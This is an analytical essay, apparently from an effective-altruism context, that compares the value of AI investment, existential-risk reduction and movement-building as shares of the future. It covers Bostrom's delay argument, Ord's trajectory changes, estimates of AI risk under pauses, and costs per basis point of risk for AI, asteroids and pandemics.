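# Comparing the value of AI investment, existential-risk work and longtermist movement-building on one scale

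## What is being compared, and on what scale

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists increasingly base their case on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of another permanent, comparably large loss of the future's value. Many of them consider artificial intelligence the largest source of that risk this century. A good deal of money depends on whether they are right. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out, doubts about such speculative threats would strengthen the case for work on poverty, global health and climate change.

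A narrower question within that debate is how much the value of a dollar differs between investing in a company that builds AI, reducing existential risk, and bringing more people into longtermism. One view is that all three affect the long-run future, including AI investment, so they can be measured in one unit and differ by only a few factors of ten. Another view is that, because the future may hold 10^30 times the value of the present, a dollar for existential-risk work is 10^30 times better than a dollar invested in the AI company.

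### The terms and the three activities

Longtermism has weaker and stronger forms. *Towards a Weaker Longtermism* (Davidmanheim, 2021), a post on the discussion forum of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good), counted the philosopher William MacAskill among the strong longtermists. MacAskill replied in the comments that longtermism makes positively influencing the long-term future one of the key moral priorities of our time, while strong longtermism makes it *the* moral priority. He was defending only the weaker view in a book, then forthcoming, though he had argued for the stronger one in an academic paper with Hilary Greaves. That paper, *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), takes the far future to begin perhaps a hundred years from now and holds that our impact on it is the most important feature of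 what we do today.

Existential risk includes more than extinction, though the two are easy to confuse. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, define an existential catastrophe as premature human extinction or any other irreversible outcome that is about as bad. A permanent worldwide tyranny could qualify even if everybody survived. A comment in *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* notes that a 20 percent existential risk therefore does not imply an 80 percent chance of survival, because some of the catastrophes included in the 20 percent leave survivors. Changes in existential risk are usually small, so a convenient unit for them is the basis point, which is one hundredth of a percentage point, or 0.0001 as a probability.

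Existential-risk work is work that aims to lower that probability. Greaves and Tarsney's examples are efforts to avoid conflict between great powers, technical safety tools for AI, and preparation for pandemics. Movement-building is spending that recruits, trains or persuades people who then work on or fund long-run causes, so it has its effect through their time and money. AI investment means supplying capital to a company that develops AI. If the capital speeds the company up, good things may arrive earlier (the timing effect), and the change of pace may also raise or lower existential risk, whether or not anyone intends it to (the risk effect).

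Each option should be judged by the value of a marginal dollar, meaning one more dollar on top of what others already spend. The average value per dollar can be a poor guide to this. In a discussion under *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, one participant considered the claim that the first billion dollars spent on existential risk is very cost-effective, and found it plausible but not obvious. To this participant, research on AI risk seemed too unsettled to offer easy wins, and it was unclear whether past efforts, apart from field-building, had done more good than harm. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't establish what a donor can achieve after that first billion has been spent.

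No one knows what a given dollar will do, so the comparison uses expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A one percent chance of saving 1,000 lives, for example, has an expected value of ten lives. The estimates vary so widely that people in this debate compare them in orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three make a factor of 1,000.

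### A very large future

Figures like 10^30 come from estimates of how many lives the future could contain. Greaves and MacAskill set out six scenarios, taken from work by Newberry. In the smallest, humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammalian species (a million years in this estimate), with ten billion lives per century, which makes 10^14 future lives. In the largest, digital minds fill the Milky Way and the count reaches 10^45. If ten billion lives stand for the present and every life counts the same, a future worth 10^30 times the present would need about 10^40 lives, which is within this range but towards the top.

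The scenarios span 31 orders of magnitude, and the largest affect the expected number of future lives far more than the smallest. A 50 percent chance of no future lives only halves that number, while a 0.01 percent chance that biological humans settle the whole galaxy adds 10^32 lives to it, however modest one's other guesses are. So anyone who doesn't rule out the largest scenarios gets an enormous expected number of future lives but can't estimate it with any precision.

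### Two claims about the long term

The puzzle about the dollar comes from running two claims together, and the thread under Davidmanheim's post is where people pulled them apart. Benjamin Todd had objected that no one says longtermist causes are astronomically more impactful than others. Ryan Carey replied that a fair minority of longtermists certainly do say it, and believe it. Darius Meissner then drew a distinction:

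- (i) The long term holds astronomically more value than the near term.
- (ii) Interventions aimed at improving the long term are astronomically more cost-effective than interventions aimed at the near term.

Meissner found (i) very plausible and (ii) rather implausible, and thought almost nobody believed (ii). This surprised another participant, jackmalde, who asked whether (ii) doesn't pretty much follow if the future is that valuable and we can do something about it.

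It is a fair question, and a little algebra answers it. Call the value of the near term N and the value of the long term F, with F equal to 10^30 times N. A long-term intervention raises F by some fraction a, so it is worth aF. A near-term intervention raises N by a fraction n. It also has side effects, and some of these reach the far future and change F by a fraction b. It is therefore worth nN + bF. The first intervention beats the second by a factor of

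aF / (nN + bF).

If b is exactly zero, the factor is a/n times 10^30, and (ii) follows from (i) unless a is extremely small. But if b is a thousand times larger than n/10^30, which is still minute, the near-term benefit nN is negligible and the factor is about a/b, without the 10^30. Getting from (i) to (ii) therefore requires the extra premise that ordinary activities leave the expected value of the far future unchanged to something like thirty decimal places.

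In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney describes the case for longtermism as starting from the size of the far future. But cost-effectiveness also depends on how much of that future a dollar can be expected to change. Meissner rejected the extra premise on the grounds that every action plausibly affects the long run somehow. This is also the main point of Tomasik's essay on why charities seldom differ astronomically, which Meissner relied on.

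Two replies in the thread raise problems for the fraction a/b, though neither makes the inference from (i) valid. jackmalde claimed to have virtually no idea how a donation to a malaria charity affects the far future, or even whether it helps or harms. That would make b unknown rather than small, and jackmalde conceded that comparing 10^30 with something undefined gets a bit weird. Oliver Habryka raised a stronger objection, that many interventions that help people now may also speed up technology and so raise existential risk, which would make b roughly zero or negative. Dividing by such a number gives a meaningless result, or in Habryka's phrase a gap of infinitely many orders of magnitude "in some sense". When an activity does expected harm, it is more accurate to state the harm and its size than to give a ratio. But Habryka's objection depends on the sign of b, and would hold whether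 the future is small or large. When pressed, Habryka claimed only medium confidence and put the sum of the side effects at something pretty low or mildly negative.

Part of the disagreement was about what "astronomically" meant. Alex HT tentatively accepted (ii), assuming the word might mean about 1,000 times, and tested that figure by comparing $10,000 for a fund that supports long-term causes with $10 million for one that supports the best-evidenced global health charities. Alex HT found such comparisons confusing but thought a factor of 1,000 was plausible, setting aside the indirect benefits to the effective altruism community. Meissner replied that 1,000 was nowhere near astronomical and that the word had been meant for something like 10^30. They may hardly have disagreed on the substance, since they were using the same word for quantities 27 orders of magnitude apart.

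As some evidence of what prominent effective altruists thought at the time, Todd cited a survey that had asked them to compare the value of dollars given to the movement's different funds. Most did not rate a dollar to one fund as even 100 times as valuable as a dollar to another, and answers at the high end were about 1,000 times. The survey is weaker evidence against (ii) than it appears, because Habryka, who took it one year, gave a moderate answer only because the other funds indirectly helped long-term work.

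### The share of the future

The algebra suggests a unit. Let V be the expected value of the whole future, near and far together. An action's share of the future is its expected effect divided by V. If one action has share a and another has share b, they are worth aV and bV, and the ratio between them is

aV / bV = a / b.

V cancels out, so the comparison between AI investment and existential-risk work does not depend on whether the future holds 10^14 lives or 10^45.

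In an invented example, a million dollars spent one way has a share of 2 × 10^-10, and the same million spent another way has a share of 10^-12. If the future holds 10^14 lives, the first use is worth 20,000 lives and the second 100. If it holds 10^45, they are worth 2 × 10^35 and 10^33. The first use is 200 times better in both cases, because the size of the future changes how many lives each use is worth but not the ratio between them.

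Measuring value as a share of the future captures effects that basis points of existential risk, though more familiar, would miss. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that reducing existential risk should not be the sole priority, because many interventions can substantially shape the long-term future through other channels. An exclusive focus would make sense only if likely futures were either extremely good or comparatively worthless, with little in between, and the paper finds the arguments for that picture inadequate. A share of the future can count making the future better or making it arrive earlier, as well as making it more probable, and a comparison with AI investment has to include earlier arrival.

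The size of the future cancels out of a comparison between two actions only if both have an estimate for their effect on the whole future. The best-known comparison in this literature deliberately omits one of those estimates. Greaves and MacAskill use antimalarial bednets as their benchmark for near-term good. Bednets save a life for around $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives, and Greaves and MacAskill state that they are not considering the long-run knock-on effects. Because the bednet figure is fixed at 0.025 lives, the result depends heavily on the size of the future. With 10^14 future lives, another use of the $100 matches bednets if its benefit equals 2.5 × 10^-16 of those lives; with 10^45, the share needed is 2.5 × 10^-47. This suits their purpose, which is to compare the best attainable far-future benefits with the best attainable near-future ones. It doesn't show how the total effects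 of bednets compare with those of existential-risk work, and Greaves and MacAskill allow that bednets might be the best way of making the far future go well, though they think this unlikely.

V can also re-enter the comparison through the estimates of a and b. Suppose an action would double the value of the mammal-length future on Earth and do nothing in any other scenario. For someone who gives galactic settlement a 0.01 percent chance, the expected future holds at least 10^32 lives, and the action's share cannot exceed about 10^-18. For someone certain that humanity will stay on Earth for a million years and then end, the share is one. Dividing the shares is easy, but estimating them is harder and depends partly on beliefs about which futures are possible.

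### Three claims that need separate arguments

The view that these activities differ in value by only a few orders of magnitude contains three claims. They are often presented together, but a person can accept one and reject another.

*One unit can measure all the activities.* This requires only that each activity has some expected effect on the future and that the future has a positive expected value to divide by. The gaps between activities could still be any size. For example, shares of 10^-10 and 10^-30 are on the same scale, though they differ by twenty orders of magnitude.

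*The ratios are modest.* This is an empirical claim about a and b. Supporting it requires estimates of what a marginal dollar does in each activity, including side effects, and cancelling V doesn't provide them.

Modest ratios do not guarantee that the comparison adds up to normal, meaning that once all effects are counted, everyday activities keep roughly the importance they seemed to have. At the invented ratio of 200, a million dollars in the weaker use does as much good as $5,000 in the stronger, so a funder who cared only about expected value would send the next dollar to the stronger use. Ordinary priorities can also stay in place when ratios are very large. Habryka believed that, as a cause, work on the long-term future is astronomically more effective than work that helps only the near term, but still thought effective altruism should not drop everything else, mainly because doing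 so would break implicit promises the movement had made to the outside world.

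## Faster AI progress and lower existential risk as shares of the future

Money that speeds up AI makes the good things in the future arrive sooner, while money that lowers existential risk makes them more likely to arrive at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the two in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), before anyone could invest in a company like OpenAI. He opened with an argument for speed, then ranked safety far above it.

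### What a delay costs

The argument for speed starts from the number of stars that could be colonised. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10^13. An advanced civilisation might surround each star with computers that perform 10^42 operations per second, while a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. The computers around each star could then run 10^25 simulated minds, for a total of 10^38 across the supercluster. So every century of delay in colonising it loses roughly 10^38 potential lives, which Bostrom put at about 10^29 per second. If only biological humans count, and ten billion could live around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives per second.

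These people never exist, so the loss matters most to those who want as many worthwhile lives as possible. Bostrom thought it would also matter on many other views, provided that they add up value across people and don't heavily discount the future. On such views, starting colonisation one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity could. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, would therefore seem to have strong reason to advance technology as fast as possible.

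Bostrom rejected that conclusion because a delay loses only a small part of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, but the delays that people could realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth "a delay of over 10 million years", and Bostrom advised utilitarians to minimise existential risk. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, authors usually apply the essay's title to the loss from extinction, although Bostrom's subject was the cost of delay.

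### Deriving the exchange rate

Bostrom gave the figure of 10 million years without the arithmetic, but the arithmetic is short. Suppose the future lasts T years and produces value at a steady rate of v per year, so that the whole is worth vT. Starting it a year earlier, with the end date unchanged, adds one more year of v. As a share of the future, that is

v / vT = 1/T.

Raising the probability of getting this future by one percentage point adds 0.01vT, which is a share of 0.01. The ratio between them is

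0.01 / (1/T) = 0.01T.

If the future lasts T years, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01T years of progress. That is 10 million years if T is 10^9, and 100 million if T is 10^10. Bostrom's figure is "over" 10 million years because he wrote of "billions" of years. Lowering risk by one basis point is worth a hundredth as much, or 100,000 years in the shorter future and a million in the longer one.

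The same arithmetic makes the figure of 10^29 lives per second much less compelling. A second is about 3 × 10^-8 of a year, so starting a billion-year future one second sooner is worth about 3 × 10^-17 of that future. Lowering existential risk by one basis point is worth 10^-4 of it, around three trillion times as much.

The comparison depends heavily on T, the length of the future. If T is the million years that a typical mammalian species lasts, a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk is worth only 10,000 years. If T is much shorter, the gap between reducing risk and speeding up AI progress narrows further.

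### One part in ten billion

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar number from a different starting point. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Greenblatt wrote that accelerating AI by a year increases the cosmic resources available to civilisation by one part in 10 billion. At that rate, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth as much as accelerating AI by 100 million years.

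Greenblatt's one part in 10 billion equals 1/T when T is 10^10, but the two measure different things. 1/T measures one year's flow of value out of a limited number of years, whereas Greenblatt was counting a stock of resources. Because the universe is expanding, a civilisation that delays setting out by a year permanently loses some galaxies it could have reached, however long it survives.

The two measures differ most in very long futures. If civilisation lasts a trillion years, a lost year of flow is 1/T, or 10^-12, of the total, while the loss of reachable resources stays at 10^-10. In a billion-year future, the lost year is ten times as large as the lost resources. For futures between one and ten billion years, the timing effect is around 10^-9 or 10^-10 on either basis.

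Greenblatt concluded that longtermists should set aside the direct effect of acceleration and look at its indirect effects. Greenblatt thought these could favor either acceleration or delay, though delay seemed better on current margins. Matthew Barnett replied that the benefits of safety work might also fade away over the long run, in which case the effect of acceleration would no longer look small by comparison.

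### Four ways to change humanity's trajectory

Bringing everything forward by a year is only one way to alter the future, and the philosopher Toby Ord has a general scheme for describing such changes. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* represents the future as a curve whose height v(t) is the value humanity produces per year at time t. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, V, which equals the average height v_avg times the duration T. The scheme works for any theory that lets us assign value to particular times and add it up. This excludes, for example, the view that what matters is the average well-being of everyone who will ever live.

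Ord then considers four idealised changes:

- An *advancement* moves the whole curve d years earlier.
- A *speed-up* runs the curve faster by a factor c. If c is 1.01, humanity does in 100 years what would have taken it 101.
- A *gain* adds a fixed amount g to the value of every year, as saving an irreplaceable species might.
- An *enhancement* multiplies the value of every year by a factor m. Improving humanity's values shortly before they become permanent could do this.

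In the table, v_now and v_end are the heights of the curve today and at the end.

| Change | New curve | Value added if the end date is fixed | Value added if the end date moves too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | v(t + d) | (v_end − v_now) × d | −v_now × d |
| Speed-up | v(ct) | (v_end − v_avg) × (1 − 1/c) × T | −v_avg × (1 − 1/c) × T |
| Gain | v(t) + g | g × T | does not apply |
| Enhancement | m × v(t) | (m − 1) × v_avg × T | does not apply |

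Dividing any of these by V turns it into a share of the future. An enhancement of one percent has a share of 0.01. For an advancement with a fixed end date, the share is

((v_end − v_now) / v_avg) × (d/T).

If humanity climbs quickly to a high plateau and stays there, the first fraction is close to one, so the formula reduces to roughly d/T. For an advancement of one year, this is 1/T, which matches Bostrom's exchange rate. His rate is therefore the plateau case of Ord's formula. The table also shows that advancements do badly in long futures because their value does not grow with T, while the value of the other three changes does.

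Ord models reducing near-term existential risk as multiplying the value of everything that follows, much as an enhancement does. If the chance of survival rises from 80 to 81 percent, the expected value of the future rises by a factor of 81/80, or 1.0125. A percentage point is then worth 0.0125 of the future's expected value rather than 0.01, because that expected value already includes a 20 percent chance of losing the future. At 50 percent survival, the share would be 0.02. These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about T, so 0.01T remains a fair approximation unless survival is very unlikely.

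The shape of the curve can matter far more. Ord mentions the possibility that humanity's resources grow with the cube of time as it spreads through space. If value grew in the same way, value at the end would be four times the average, and a year's advance would be worth 4/T of the future's total value. In a billion-year future, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would then be worth 2.5 million years of progress instead of 10 million. In the extreme case of exponential growth, with value rising two percent a year until a fixed end date, advancing progress by a year would make every later moment two percent better. That year would be worth about two percentage points of existential risk, and most of the case for putting safety first would disappear. Ord doubts that value can grow exponentially for so long, given the physical limits on growth, and it is hard to see how it could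 do so for even a fraction of a billion years.

Making a breakthrough that somebody else would have made later only brings it forward. Agriculture, for instance, arose independently in at least five parts of the world. Ord counts such a change as an advancement, which is a weaker claim for AI than a permanent speed-up of history. Likewise, when one AI company beats another to a system by six months, it brings progress forward by at most six months. Ord suspects that advancing all of progress by a year might take something like a year's effort from everyone alive, so realistic projects would advance it by days. One day is about 3 × 10^-12 of a billion-year future.

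### Whether the end date moves

Whether an advancement has positive or negative value depends on what eventually ends civilisation. Suppose progress jumps ahead by one year. Let A be the value of the coming year, B the value of everything after it until the end, and C the value of the extra year humanity would have if the end came a year later. By default, the future is worth A + B.

If the end date is fixed, humanity skips A, a year at today's level, and gains C, a year at the final level. The future is then worth B + C instead of A + B, a change of C − A. If the end comes when humanity reaches a certain stage of development, progress brings the end forward too. The future is then worth only B, a change of −A, because humanity loses a year at today's level and reaches the good years sooner without getting more of them.

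In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord distinguishes ways humanity could end whose timing doesn't depend on progress from those that might come earlier if progress did. The first kind includes the death of the sun, a supervolcano or an asteroid, while the second could include a nuclear war, the exhaustion of resources or a slow decline into bureaucracy. Ord takes no position on which kind is more likely and does not claim that progress is bad. He argues that historical evidence about how much progress has improved people's lives can't settle whether more of it is good, because that evidence leaves out any effect on when humanity ends.

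The two cases differ greatly in size as well as in sign. In an invented example, humanity produces one unit of value per year now and 1,000 per year at the end. A year's advance adds 999 units if the end date is fixed and subtracts one unit if it moves. With a probability q that it moves, the expected change is

(1 − q) × 1,000 − 1,

which is negative only if q exceeds 99.9 percent. For people who expect the future to be much better than the present, then, doubt about the end date mostly shrinks the benefit of speed and seldom reverses it. For people who expect the future to resemble the present, an advancement was worth little to begin with.

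An advancement may also be temporary. Humanity might reach its full extent in the universe a year sooner but still decline on the original schedule as the stars burn out. The benefit then depends on how good things are when the lead ends, whether or not the final end date would have moved. Ord reads Bostrom's essay as describing this kind of advancement, so the concern about end dates does not undermine the exchange rate of 0.01T.

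### Adding the risk effect

All of this concerns the timing effect alone. With AI, an earlier arrival almost certainly changes existential risk as well. Let k be the increase in existential risk when advanced AI arrives a year sooner, so that k is negative if an earlier arrival is safer. The share of the future from a year's acceleration is then roughly

1/T − k.

The risk effect outweighs the timing effect once the magnitude of k exceeds 1/T. In a billion-year future, that threshold is one in a billion, or a hundred-thousandth of a basis point. In a ten-billion-year future, it is ten times lower.

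The timing effect could decide the matter only if the ways speed raises risk and the ways it lowers risk cancelled out to about nine decimal places, and nobody can estimate k that precisely. For a longtermist, the sign of k therefore determines whether faster AI is good or bad, and the size of k determines how good or bad it is. Ord similarly concluded that progress in general would need side effects, such as better defensive technology or wiser collective decisions, to beat existential-risk reduction over the long term.

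Two processes determine k. While people wait to deploy AI, they may learn to make it safer, but they also remain exposed to dangers that a well-behaved AI could have removed. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares these two effects. Here p is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe if people deploy it now, and b is the yearly risk from everything else. Waiting another year improves the overall chance of survival as long as p falls by more than b over that year, after a small adjustment for the chance that AI would have caused a catastrophe anyway.

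Suppose p starts at 10 percent and falls by a twentieth of its current level each year, while b is 0.1 percent a year. In the first year, waiting removes about 0.5 percentage points of AI risk and adds 0.1 points of other risk, so k is about 0.4 points. The gain from waiting shrinks as p falls, and the best time to deploy is after a little over 30 years, when p has reached about 2 percent. This example shows how a risk of a few percent can be a rational gamble. Binder was surprised at how easily that could happen. If b were 0.003 percent, the best wait would be about a century. In the same calculation, the timing effect adds 1/T to b, which for a billion-year future changes 0.1 percent to 0.1000001 percent.

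### How much risk an extra year removes

The main argument that faster AI is more dangerous is that it leaves less time for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people in practically every field) created in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that solving alignment would take about 50 years at a steady pace. Each year of research would then reduce the risk by about one percentage point. McAleese called these numbers very uncertain and aimed only to get within a factor of ten. That is precise enough here, because one percentage point is ten million times the timing effect in a billion-year future.

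More recent work implies much larger figures for the period just before superintelligence. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Gan takes the main inputs from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios about AI. The project's example runs from when AI fully automates software engineering until it outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors judged each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40 percent.

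Gan represents the second case as a 12-month pause at the start, while safety research continues at its usual level. Each month of research has to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger to reproduce the drop from 75 to 40 percent. Twelve months cut the later danger to 36 percent of what it would have been, and waiting adds very little danger because the first models in the period are relatively weak. The implied k for losing that year is 35 percentage points.

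That number depends on untested judgments. Gan describes the scenario as an illustration of what the AI Futures Project's example implies, and notes that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes. Gan also assumes that the regulatory regime is equivalent to a one-year pause. If research were half as productive and the full-speed risk still 75 percent, the same pause would leave a risk of about 57 percent, and k would be 18 points. Other forecasters start from a much lower risk, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. With a full-speed risk of 5 percent and the original productivity, the pause removes about 3 points, which still puts k above McAleese's estimate.

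A longer delay probably reduces risk by less per year. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a course called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the plan, still gives it roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. Compared with the 75 percent at full speed, that would be a reduction of 60 percentage points over ten years, or 6 points a year on average. This probably overstates the effect of delay alone, since Plan A also requires companies in different countries to work transparently under an international deal. Advocates of spreading development over about a decade also expect it to give governments more time to make policy, and to soften job losses and the concentration of power, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

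### How speed could lower risk

McAleese also estimated how much a delay would increase exposure to other dangers, using figures from Ord's book *The Precipice*. The estimate depends on whether a danger is a *state risk*, which builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, or a *step risk*, which comes with a particular transition such as the invention of a new weapon. Natural disasters are a state risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. Adding nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics brings the total to about 0.003 percentage points a year. If those were the only other dangers, McAleese's one percentage point a year from alignment research would be about 300 times as large.

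The risks from new technologies other than AI are more serious. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-made risks, many of them unforeseen, add up to about 8 percent this century, close to the 10 percent for AI. An aligned superintelligence built before these technologies might help humanity handle them safely. If AI came last, humanity would have to survive them without that help and then face the risk from AI as well. McAleese considered this the strongest argument for faster AI progress, but objected that developing AI sooner also leaves less time to make it safe.

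The table compares these estimates. A minus sign means that faster AI lowers the risk, and the last column gives each effect's size relative to the timing effect in a billion-year future.

| What a year's acceleration changes | Change in existential risk, percentage points | Multiple of the timing effect |
|---|---|---|
| A year less exposure to natural disasters (McAleese) | −0.0001 | 1,000 |
| A year less exposure to all state risks (McAleese) | −0.003 | 30,000 |
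| A year less exposure to other new technologies, with the 8 percent spread evenly over a century | −0.08 | 800,000 |
| A year less alignment research (McAleese) | +1 | 10 million |
| A year less of Plan A's delay, on average | +6 | 60 million |
| No 12-month pause before superintelligence (Gan) | +35 | 350 million |

If these numbers are right, faster AI raises existential risk by a wide margin. The row for other technologies is the weakest part of that conclusion, because step risks aren't spread evenly over time. If the ability to engineer a deadly pandemic spread widely in one year, having an aligned superintelligence just before then could by itself lower the risk by several points. McAleese accepted that acceleration might reduce total risk if the other step risks exceed the risk from AI or are rising. But some of them may be rising because of AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing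 for Superintelligence*, suggests that systems slightly short of human level could spread the ability to make biological weapons or help to trigger a major war. Such dangers make it risky to remain at that stage for long, but they are not a reason to reach it sooner.

Economists have a more general argument for speed. As *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises it, faster technological development never raises existential risk and may lower it, because it can bring safety forward. One mechanism, which Bostrom attributes to Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that richer societies are willing to spend more on protection. Even if faster growth makes the next few years riskier, it then shortens the period in which a society can build doomsday technologies but can't yet afford to guard against them.

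Gan's model shows when this argument works. Without safety research, the total danger in the model has two parts: one grows with the time spent at each level of capability, and the other depends only on how far capability advances. Going faster reduces the first part and doesn't change the second, so it can only help. If the model includes safety research, going slower also gives that research time to reduce the danger. Much of the disagreement about k is therefore about where safety comes from. Going faster loses little safety if safety comes mainly with capability and wealth, but a lot if it takes years of work that people can't compress.

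The answer may depend on the stage of AI development. Bostrom expects moderate progress on safety until researchers have the actual system, then very rapid progress for weeks to months, fast progress for another year or so, and diminishing returns after that. Gan reports a related argument from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that today's models have already made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If so, losing a year just after human-level AI becomes available reduces safety much more than losing a year beforehand. Going faster early on might even be worthwhile if it allowed a longer pause at the end. But anyone who speeds up the early stage has to rely on somebody else to arrange the pause.

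Pauses can also backfire. Bostrom warns, among other things, that work might move to less scrupulous developers or into military programmes, and that pausing too early might discredit later calls for a pause. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could leap ahead when the pause ended. McAleese adds that cheap, abundant hardware would let more groups build a superintelligence, including some too small to employ safety teams. These are reasons to expect k to depend on what causes the delay, but they have little bearing on a small change in a single company's pace.

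### The view from people alive today

Bostrom's 2003 essay made an exception for people who care only about those who already exist. If none of those people will live to see the stars colonised, extinction is bad because it cuts their lives short, by perhaps 40 years on average for each of the six billion people then alive. That would be a vast disaster, but Bostrom placed it in the same range as poverty and disease. If some of them might live long enough to benefit, speed matters in its own right, because those who die of old age in the meantime miss the benefits.

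In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if it goes well. Launching it at once then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström considers the paper a case for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom warns in the introduction to the forum version that the paper leaves out an analysis in terms of existential risk, which Bostrom had planned to include but may never write. The 97 percent threshold is therefore no guide for someone concerned mainly with future generations.

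For people who do take this view, a year's delay costs incomparably more than one part in a billion. Bostrom's model gives everyone a one-in-40 chance of dying in each year without superintelligence, which fits the 40 years of remaining life but is about three times the actual death rate. If P is the chance that the launch goes wrong, the model implies that waiting is worthwhile only when the yearly fall in P is greater than

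(1 − P)/40 − 1/1,400.

When the starting risk P is small, a delay must lower it by about 2.4 percentage points a year to be justified. At McAleese's starting risk of 50 percent, the threshold is about 1.2 points, so a reduction of one point a year from alignment research would fall just short. At the 75 percent in Gan's scenario, the threshold is about half a point, and a pause that removed 35 points would be worth the lives lost during it.

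## How much risk a dollar of existential-risk work removes

Faster AI progress may raise existential risk by a percentage point or more for each year gained. To compare an investor's dollar with a donor's, we also need to know how much it costs to reduce existential risk.

The cost depends on how large the risk is, how much of it the work removes, and how much the work costs. If r is the probability of a catastrophe, f the fraction of that probability a programme removes, and C the programme's cost, then the probability falls by r × f and each basis point costs

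C / (10,000 × r × f).

Greaves and MacAskill assign at least a 0.1 percent chance to an AI catastrophe this century that is as bad as extinction, and estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove at least 1 percent of that risk. The spending would therefore lower the probability by at least 0.001 × 0.01, or a tenth of a basis point. At that rate, a whole basis point costs at most $10 billion.

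They meant both inputs to be conservative. The experts they cite tend to put the risk between 1 and 10 percent, with a median of 5 percent in two surveys. At 5 percent, with all else equal, the price falls to $200 million. This assumes that $1 billion removes the same fraction of a large risk as of a small one. If the risk is high because alignment is very difficult, the same money may remove a smaller fraction, and the price would then fall by less.

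### Asteroids and pandemics

Asteroid detection has much better data than AI safety, but reducing risk this way costs far more. NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which began in 1996, had cost $71 million by 2012. By then it had tracked over 90 percent of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and had tracked those at least 10 kilometres wide over almost the whole sky. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an impact by one of the larger asteroids would have a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut that chance by a twentieth. On these assumptions, the survey reduced extinction risk by at least 5 × 10^-16 per $100, or at most $20 trillion per basis point.

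Further spending would remove much less risk per dollar. Finding any remaining asteroids of that size would cost up to $1.2 billion, about 17 times as much as the survey, and would remove about a hundredth as much risk, because the chance of such an impact in the next century is only 1 in 150 million. That is about $36,000 trillion per basis point, some 1,800 times the average for the work already done. Nobody could buy a full basis point, because the remaining extinction risk from these asteroids is less than a millionth of one.

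For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill use an estimate that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would cut extinction risk by at least 1 percent of its current level. They put that risk at 1 in 22,000 over the next century, so removing one basis point of risk costs about $55 trillion. The three methods in the study they draw on give risks from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50, which correspond to costs from $1,500 trillion down to $125 billion per basis point. Greaves and MacAskill also note that $250 billion is at the extreme upper end of the expected cost, and that the healthcare spending wasn't designed specifically to prevent extinction. A project aimed at engineered pathogens could be much cheaper per basis point.

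### Counting only people alive today

Governments already put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue from this practice that governments should spend more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations are given no weight. Their proposed measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect these measures to lower the decade's risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, and their best guess is 0.5 points. That is at most $40 billion per basis point at the lower estimate and at most $8 billion at the best guess.

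In their cost-benefit test, a 0.1-point reduction in risk saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7 percent a year. About 80 percent of the discounted benefit, $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the measures pass the test even if benefits to everyone else are excluded.

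The prices of $8 billion and $40 billion are not directly comparable with those for AI. A catastrophe that kills five billion people need not be existential. Ord, whose risk estimates Shulman and Thornley use, puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5 percent but the existential risk from it at 1 in 1,000. If half of the catastrophes averted would have been existential, removing each basis point of existential risk would cost twice as much. The money also goes mostly to biological threats, and AI safety and governance receive at most $10 billion of the itemised budget of about $320 billion.

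An economist at Stanford, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, argues for far larger sums. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. To find how much of the risk money can remove, Jones uses the function

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

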